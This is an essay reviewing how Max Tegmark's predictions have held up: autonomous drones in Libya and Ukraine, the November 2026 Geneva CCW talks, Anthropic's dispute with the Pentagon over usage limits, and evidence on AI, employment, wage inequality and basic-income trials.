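### From Libya to Ukraine

The drone in the first widely reported use of an autonomous weapon may not have been operating autonomously. In 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces allied to the government had hunted down retreating fighters in 2020 with weapons that included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish-made drone. The panel wrote that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that a Kargu-2 had selected a target by itself there, or that one had killed anybody. The manufacturer said that an operator has to approve an attack.

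This problem of evidence has persisted. In August 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wrote in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* that autonomous weapons are "already a reality". Yet Swissinfo reports that at a press conference in Geneva that year, neither the UN nor the Red Cross could confirm that anyone had ever used one. Both statements can be true, because wreckage may show that a drone was able to choose its own target but rarely shows whether a person chose the target in that case.

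The forecast of cheap weapons has held up very well. Tegmark expected small killer drones to cost little more than a smartphone. In 2025 Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones for some $2.6 billion, or roughly $600 each. President Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had produced 1.5 million drones of all kinds in the past year, according to a Reuters report cited in *Autonomous Systems Wage War*. Autonomy costs extra, at about $1,500 per guidance kit under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million, in which the company Auterion agreed to supply Ukraine with 33,000 kits by the end of 2025.

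Armies buy such kits because of jamming. Drones piloted by radio often lose their link close to the target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that letting software handle the final approach raised the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. Jamming therefore pushes armies towards autonomy, but they can also counter it while keeping the pilot in charge. Both sides fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect.

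A person still chooses the target for most drones in Ukraine. The main claimed exception is Russia's Veter drone, which can reportedly detect and engage targets by itself. KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags* puts the number deployed at about 3,000, but that figure comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. In November 2026, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reported activists' view that drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflict zones, but not widely.

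Armed groups and criminals have taken up drones much as Scharre predicted. Attackers targeted Venezuela's president with two explosive-carrying drones in 2018 and the Iraqi prime minister's home with more in 2021, but both men survived. Mexican cartels drop bombs from drones. These groups have mostly used commercial or homemade drones, often flown by a person, and did not need to wait for military weapons to reach the black market.

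The chapter's most frightening example is a drone that is given a person's photo and address, finds and kills them, and then destroys itself. Nine years after the book's publication, no confirmed case of such an assassination is publicly known. The parts are all available, so Scharre's point about institutions may explain the absence better than any technical obstacle, and killers also have simpler methods.

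The UN and the Red Cross said in a joint statement that a race towards greater autonomy in weapons was "already well underway", according to PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Much of the pressure came from a war in which both sides needed weapons that would work under jamming. This differs somewhat from the letter's account, in which one power pushes ahead and the rest follow.

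### The Geneva talks of November 2026

Countries discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 members. In 1995 it produced a ban on blinding laser weapons, which the open letter cites as a success. But members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

An expert group finished three years of work in September 2026 with a report that Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called significantly watered down. The five-yearly review conference followed in November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules. Around 100 countries supported the idea, according to The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), while the United States, Russia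 and Israel opposed binding measures.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. The United States, which had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command only the month before, asked for five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France wanted a mix of binding and non-binding parts. ABC News attributes the Russian and US positions to a wish to develop the weapons with fewer restrictions. The Russian delegation reportedly said instead that it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind.

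*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft text changed during the last night of negotiations. Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, but the sequence of drafts is still informative. A "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases, and by 3:30 they were no longer in the text.

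In their final decision, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which could be binding or optional. A group of experts will report back in 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. Tegmark, quoted by ABC News, complained that states had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year, while these weapons enable atrocities".

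His complaint is fair, but the outcome also counts against his argument. He thought great powers should want a ban because they had the most to lose, but the two largest nuclear powers did the most to prevent one. They may be misjudging their interests. Still, Russia is fighting a war in which drones matter enormously, and expecting it to give up an advantage now so that fewer terrorists have these weapons later is asking a lot.

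Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Neither the United States nor Russia joined those treaties, and several of Russia's neighbours have recently left the landmine treaty because they feel threatened. A treaty among willing countries might make autonomous weapons less respectable, but it would not bind the countries racing to develop them.

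### Military and civilian money

Tegmark worried that military spending on AI might soon overtake civilian investment. He compared more than $1 billion of civilian AI investment in 2016 with a Pentagon request of $12 to 15 billion for AI-related projects.

The comparison was weak from the start because the $1 billion figure evidently left out what large technology companies spent on their own AI research and deployment. In June 2017 the McKinsey Global Institute estimated that these companies had spent $20 to 30 billion on AI in 2016, mostly on this internal work.

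Since then civilian spending has pulled far ahead. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for drones and autonomous warfare, up from $13.4 billion for autonomy the year before. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion in combined capital spending for 2026. The categories differ considerably, since the companies' total includes warehouses and ordinary servers, and the Pentagon's includes aircraft and boats. But even if only a quarter of the companies' spending went to AI, it would be more than three times the Pentagon's request.

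### Anthropic and the Pentagon

One result is that the US military now buys its most capable AI from civilian companies, whose staff may object to how it uses their work. The open letter claimed that most AI researchers "have no interest in building AI weapons", just as most chemists have no interest in building chemical weapons. Stop Killer Robots, citing the Future of Life Institute's count, reports that 2,981 AI and robotics researchers signed the letter.

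In February 2026, the Pentagon insisted that Anthropic let it use the Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. More than 100 Google workers asked their company for similar limits, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). DW reports that a Pentagon spokesman denied wanting AI weapons that operate without human involvement, which makes it harder to see why the Pentagon found the weapons limit unacceptable.

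Anthropic's refusal supports the letter less than it first appears to. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, objects that today's models are too unreliable for such weapons and that proper oversight doesn't exist. He also writes that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and that Anthropic had offered to help make them more reliable. The letter likens AI researchers to chemists who have no interest in building chemical weapons, and an offer to help improve autonomous weapons doesn't fit that attitude.

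The open letter against autonomous weapons said that most AI researchers, like most chemists, have no interest in building weapons, but several leading AI companies now have close ties to the military. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the letter, and in 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons. Elon Musk signed too, and Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that his companies SpaceX and xAI were competing in a Pentagon contest to develop autonomous drone swarms. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) reports that contract records The Intercept obtained by suing show close ties between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Company policy is imperfect evidence of what researchers want, but the comparison with chemists no longer describes the industry well.

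The Pentagon responded to Anthropic's refusal by labelling the company a supply chain risk, which Amodei says no American company had been before. By September 2026, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

The courts have split. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it, and her ruling was still in effect in late September. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority thought that Claude's built-in restrictions could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The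 dissenting judge wrote that the law does not cover the risk of a company honestly enforcing its stated limits.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the government, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to rehear this case as well.

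## Jobs, wages and inequality

Tegmark's last question is about automation and jobs. The best outcome he describes is what the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, then his colleague at MIT, calls "Digital Athens". The citizens of ancient Athens had leisure for politics and art mainly because slaves did much of the work, and in Brynjolfsson's version robots would do it instead.

If everyone's hourly pay kept rising, people who wanted more leisure could work less. According to Tegmark, incomes rose for Americans at all income levels until the mid-1970s. After that, most of the gains went to the richest 1%, while the incomes of the bottom 90% stagnated.

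### Skill, ownership and superstars

Many on the political left blame inequality on globalisation or tax cuts for the rich. Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, also of MIT, mainly blame digital technology, which they think raises it in three ways. First, it replaces old jobs with ones that need more skill, which rewards education. Since the mid-1970s, pay has risen about 25% for people with graduate degrees and fallen 30% for the average high school dropout.

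Digital technology also favours owners over workers, because a company can sell another copy of a film or a tax program at almost no cost and without hiring anyone. Google, Apple and Facebook had almost the same combined revenue in 2014 as Detroit's three big carmakers had in 1990, but they had about a ninth as many employees and were worth thirty times more on the stock market.

Technology also favours superstars. Few people will pay for the tenth-best tax software when they can download the best, so a handful of sellers take most of the market.

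The skill gap in pay has not widened steadily. When US employers struggled to find staff after the pandemic, pay rose fastest for the lowest-paid workers. David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew estimated in 2023 that this had reversed about a third of the increase in the pay gap between high and low earners since 1980. Technology kept advancing in those years, so competition for workers evidently has a large effect on the gap too. The narrowing has since stopped, and by 2025 the Atlanta Fed's wage tracker showed slower pay growth for the lowest-paid quarter of workers than for the highest-paid.

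AI may help less skilled workers catch up with others in the same job. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs*, a review by Stanford economists, describes a call centre where an AI assistant helped novice and less skilled agents resolve 30% more issues per hour, while the best agents did not improve. But in Kenya, weaker entrepreneurs who used an AI adviser made less money than those without it, because they followed generic advice that didn't suit their businesses.

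The evidence that income is shifting from workers to owners is stronger than it was in 2017. The labour share, the part of output that workers receive as pay and benefits, was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*. By the second quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 52.8%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. A separate official measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, fell to 49.6% in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

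EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) describes a speech in which Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said that the fall in workers' share of income began in 2001. That fits Brynjolfsson and McAfee's account, which dates the shift to about 2000, but it means that most of the fall came before generative AI. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalisation among the causes. Pay can still rise while workers' share falls, as long as output rises faster.

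Wealth has also become more concentrated. Tegmark reports that the bottom 90% of US households had an average net worth of about $85,000 in 2012, the same as 25 years earlier, while the top 1% had more than doubled theirs to $14 million. In the third quarter of 2025, the top 1% held 31.7% of household wealth, the highest share since the Federal Reserve's data series began in 1989.

### The dispute over top incomes

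Economists disagree about how much the richest Americans' share of income has grown. Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman find a large rise, while Gerald Auten and David Splinter find a small one. Both teams accept that the top 1%'s share of the income reported on US tax returns rose from 8.0% in 1979 to 17.6% in 2019, but they disagree about who receives the income that doesn't appear on those returns. Brookings' *Measuring income inequality* compares their estimates of income after taxes and government benefits. Between 1960 and 2019, the top 1%'s share rose from 9% to 15% in Piketty, Saez and Zucman's estimates and from 8% to 9% in Auten and Splinter's.

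In *Income Inequality in the United States*, Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2026) trace about three-quarters of the difference to eight choices of method. The biggest of these involves partnerships, private businesses whose owners pay the tax on the profits themselves. Tax rules let partnerships write off their assets faster than the assets lose value, which kept about $411 billion of income off tax returns in 2019. Auten and Splinter allocate most of this income in proportion to write-offs by sole proprietors, such as ride-share drivers and small shopkeepers. The top 1% earn 60–70% of partnership income, but Auten and Splinter assign them only about 11% of the untaxed part.

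Auten and Splinter also have a reasonable complaint about how income hidden from the tax authorities is counted. In a reply on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *The Piketty-Saez-Zucman response to Auten and Splinter* (2023), Splinter cites a study that traced only 5% of underreported income to the top 1% by reported income. Piketty and colleagues assign that group about half of underreported business income, but they calculate that this choice accounts for only 5% of the disagreement about the trend.

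Tegmark's picture, in which the bottom 90% gained close to nothing, is probably too bleak. In *Top 1 Percent Income Shares*, Auten and Splinter (2019) show how much estimates of inequality depend on the method, including whether it counts employer benefits and social insurance. They put the top 1%'s share of income in 2014 at 13.1%, while the Congressional Budget Office had 16.7% and an older method based on tax returns had 21.5%. Piketty and colleagues have the better argument about partnerships, although nobody can fully trace who owns these businesses. The top share has therefore probably risen by more than Auten and Splinter find.

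The dispute also matters for explaining what causes inequality. Many of the partnerships with large untaxed incomes are real-estate companies, oil and gas firms and sports teams. Their owners got richer partly through tax rules, which have little to do with digital technology.

### How wages could fall below the cost of living

Tegmark calls people "job optimists" if they expect new and better jobs to replace the automated ones. "Job pessimists" expect more and more people to become unemployable. They argue that no buyer will pay a person more for a task than the cheapest alternative costs. As machines get cheaper, the most a person can earn from the task falls, and nothing in the market stops it from falling below the cost of living.

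Suppose someone writes ten reports an hour at $3 each, earning $30 an hour. A machine then starts writing equally good reports for $1 each. Customers will now pay the person at most $1 a report, so an hour's work earns at most $10. To earn $30 an hour again, the person would have to write thirty reports an hour. If the machine's price drops to 10 cents a report, writing ten reports earns at most $1.

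The usual reply is that the writer will move to another task. This is possible as long as there are enough tasks that machines cannot do more cheaply. The economist Noah Smith argued in 2024 that people could still find other tasks even if machines were better at everything, because computing power is limited and its owners will use it where it earns most, leaving other work to people. But that only guarantees people some work. If companies can keep adding machines for less than it costs a person to live, that work can still pay too little to live on.

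Demand may also grow, since customers who pay $1 for a report may order many more, but the machine would write those too. Extra demand helps workers only if part of the job still needs a person.

Checking might be such a part. Suppose a person can check 60 machine-written reports an hour, and customers pay 50 cents for each check. The checker earns $30 an hour, and a checked report costs $1.50, half the old price. Economists say that machines can complement people in this way. But one checker handles as many reports as six writers used to produce, so employment falls unless demand grows sixfold. The checking job disappears once a machine can check reports equally well for a few cents.

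The pessimists' conclusion therefore follows if machines eventually do everything people do, at lower cost and in nearly unlimited numbers. Until then, wages depend on how much useful work machines still do badly or expensively.

Tegmark borrows an analogy from the economist Gregory Clark to show why past experience may be a poor guide. Two horses look at an early car in 1900, and one assures the other that new jobs for horses will turn up, as they always have. The US horse population fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. The economist Wassily Leontief made the same comparison in the early 1980s, according to a book excerpt from Macmillan.

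The analogy with horses is a good reply to anyone who thinks new jobs must appear because they always have, but it is weaker as a forecast of poverty. Horses mostly supplied muscle power and could not switch to mental work. They also owned nothing and could not vote, whereas people can own shares in the machines or vote to tax those who do. Tegmark points out that the number of horses has more than tripled since 1960, because people like to keep them for sport and company. This is less reassuring than he intends, because those horses depend entirely on their owners' goodwill.

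Tegmark suggests that if AI keeps improving, the optimists might be right in the short term and the pessimists in the long term. He doesn't say when the short term ends, so nothing that has happened by 2026 could prove him wrong.

### Are most jobs new?

Optimists also point to jobs that nobody had imagined before, such as web designer. To give the pessimists' response, Tegmark ranks the government's 535 occupational categories by how many of the 149 million Americans employed in 2015 worked in each. Software developers, the largest category that computers created, rank twenty-first, with less than 1% of jobs. Pessimists conclude that people have mostly crowded into old occupations that machines have not yet taken over.

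Autor and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite result in *New Frontiers* (2024). They compared the US census's detailed lists of job titles from 1940 onward and estimated that about 60% of workers in 2018 did kinds of work that had appeared since 1940. The new jobs include wind turbine technician, mental-health counsellor and sommelier.

Both results can be right because one list is much more detailed than the other. A sommelier is a new entry in a list of tens of thousands of titles, but may count as a waiter, an old occupation, in a list of 535. Tegmark also counted only occupations that computer technology created, which excludes sommeliers on any list. His ranking therefore misses most new specialities. The detailed list may exaggerate the change, since some new titles describe work that people already did under another name.

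The wage argument depends more on whether new work appears as fast as machines take over old work. Autor and colleagues give the pessimists some support. They found that automation has reduced demand for labour more strongly over the past four decades than before, while the technologies that create new work have not had a correspondingly stronger effect.

### AI and employment so far

Brynjolfsson, now at Stanford, studied AI and jobs with Chandar and Chen in *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2026). They used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do, and compared employment in June 2026 with November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

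They found no widespread job losses. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% below where it would have been if it had grown as fast as their employment in other jobs. The gap had been 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

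Companies cut back mostly by hiring fewer young people rather than by dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and were absent where people use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people can learn from books more easily than knowledge they gain from experience. If so, AI may partly reverse the first of Tegmark's three mechanisms, because much of what a degree provides is book knowledge.

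Critics doubt that AI caused the whole gap. As SIEPR notes, US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, and two papers found that hiring in exposed occupations started to fall after that but before ChatGPT's release. AI was also not very capable in 2022. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for such influences, the decline among entry-level workers became notable only in 2024. The gap also shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in their payroll sample, which contains too many large firms.

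Other studies find little effect. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. This is consistent with the payroll study, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job and works in a shop is not unemployed. Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung* describes a Danish study that matched a survey of 25,000 workers to government records and found that using AI had no effect on earnings or hours. But that study measured people who already had jobs, and the American losses come from reduced hiring.

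AI has probably kept some young people from getting a first job in an exposed occupation, though nobody can say how many. There is no sign yet of the mass unemployment that the pessimists expect.

### How the career advice has aged

Tegmark advised his children to choose work that involves creativity, dealing with people or an unpredictable environment. AI's ability to do a job's tasks has turned out to be a poor predictor of how many people have that job.

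| Job | Tegmark's advice in 2017 | AI or robots at the tasks | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | Safe bet | Very strong | Growing slowly, but down among the young |
| Lawyer | Safe bet | Strong at drafting | Strong |
| Artist | Safe bet | Strong | Some illustrators report lost work |
| Writer or actor | No serious machine competition soon | Strong | Many novelists report lost income; unclear for actors |
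| Driver | Likely to go soon | Good in some cities | More truck drivers than in 2016 |
| Cashier | Being automated | Partial | Down by about a tenth |
| Warehouse worker | Being automated | Partial | Up strongly since 2017 |
| Image-reading radiologist | Replaced by AI | Strong | Shortage |

The advice was wrong about whether AI could do programmers' tasks. Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that its Claude models had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions the month before. Anthropic is not a typical employer, and SIEPR reports that employment in coding-heavy occupations is still growing, though more slowly. Job advertisements for software developers have grown faster than those for other occupations over the past year. But the advice was for children, who will need a first job, and young developers are among the workers whose employment has fallen most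 clearly.

Lawyers have done better. AI speeds up contract drafting, but the National Association for Law Placement found that a record 93.4% of 2024 US law graduates had jobs ten months after graduating.

Tegmark warned would-be writers and actors about competition from superstars, but thought they would face no serious competition from machines "anytime soon". That prediction was wrong within about six years. In a University of Cambridge survey published in November 2025, 39% of British novelists said generative AI had reduced their income. In a 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, 26% of illustrators said they had lost work to it. People who have lost work may be more likely to answer such surveys, but the competition is plainly real. Actors won contract limits on digital replicas after their 2023 strike. AI's effect on their jobs is hard to separate from that of the wider slump in film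 and television production.

Tegmark expected drivers to lose their jobs fairly soon. Waymo's robotaxis are safe enough, but the company gave only about 15 million rides in 2025, while Uber handled more than 13 billion trips and deliveries worldwide. The number of US heavy-truck drivers rose from about 1.7 million in 2016 to about 2.1 million in 2024. Warehousing and storage companies employed about one million Americans in 2017 and about 1.8 million in 2025, the year Amazon installed its millionth robot. Online shopping grew so fast that warehouses needed more robots and more people, an example of the optimists' argument about demand.

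Tegmark's most specific career advice was that future doctors should not become the radiologist who reads the scans and "gets replaced by IBM's Watson". IBM sold most of its Watson health business in 2022, but AI from other developers has become very good at reading scans. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues published in The Lancet in January 2026, radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual two radiologists without it. False alarms did not increase. Interim results had shown that using AI reduced the work of reading scans by 44%.

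Yet US hospitals are short of radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year, and that average pay reached $520,000. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, and hospitals order more scans when reading them gets faster. In the Swedish trial, AI mostly replaced the second reader, and a radiologist still made the decision.

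Tegmark's question about creativity has been the least useful of the three, because AI could write and draw before it could reliably stack shelves. His prediction that many jobs would lose tasks without disappearing was sounder.

### Income and purpose without jobs

If the pessimists are eventually right, people will need another source of income. Tegmark argues that once machines make everything at minimal cost, fairly modest taxes could pay for a basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. Governments could also provide free services, or pay people to care for children and the elderly even if robots could do it. He stresses that sharing the wealth is possible but far from certain. At today's output the taxes would not be modest, because paying every US adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of the economy.

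When the book came out, Finland was running one of the first large trials of basic income. In 2017 and 2018 it paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, which they kept if they found work. In the second year they worked about 78 days, six more than the comparison group. But Finland tightened its unemployment rules that year, which affected the comparison group more, so the result is hard to interpret. Recipients rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for the others, but most people in both groups did not answer the survey.

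The US research group OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years from late 2020, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that the first group worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the second and earned about $1,500 a year less, not counting the payments. They spent much of the extra time on leisure. Their stress fell and their mental health improved in the first year, but these effects had faded by the second.

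These trials suggest that a modest payment does not make most people stop working. They cannot show how a society without jobs would fare, because the recipients could still look for work, knew the money would end, and lived among people who mostly had jobs. The money also did not have to come from taxing a population in which hardly anyone earned a wage.

Tegmark thinks people can also find purpose outside work. Jobs can give people friends and colleagues, self-respect, the pleasure of doing something well, and a sense that others need them. He argues that families, clubs, sports, learning and religious groups can provide all of these. Many children, students and homemakers thrive without jobs, though he admits that many heirs throughout history have been bored and unhappy.

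He also cites a 2012 review, which found that unemployment tends to harm well-being in the long run, while retirement has mixed effects. This supports him to some extent, because retired people also lack jobs, but they usually have a pension and are rarely seen as failures. Much of the harm of unemployment may therefore come from lost income and status. But most retired people worked for decades, and it is much less clear how people would fare if they had never expected to work.
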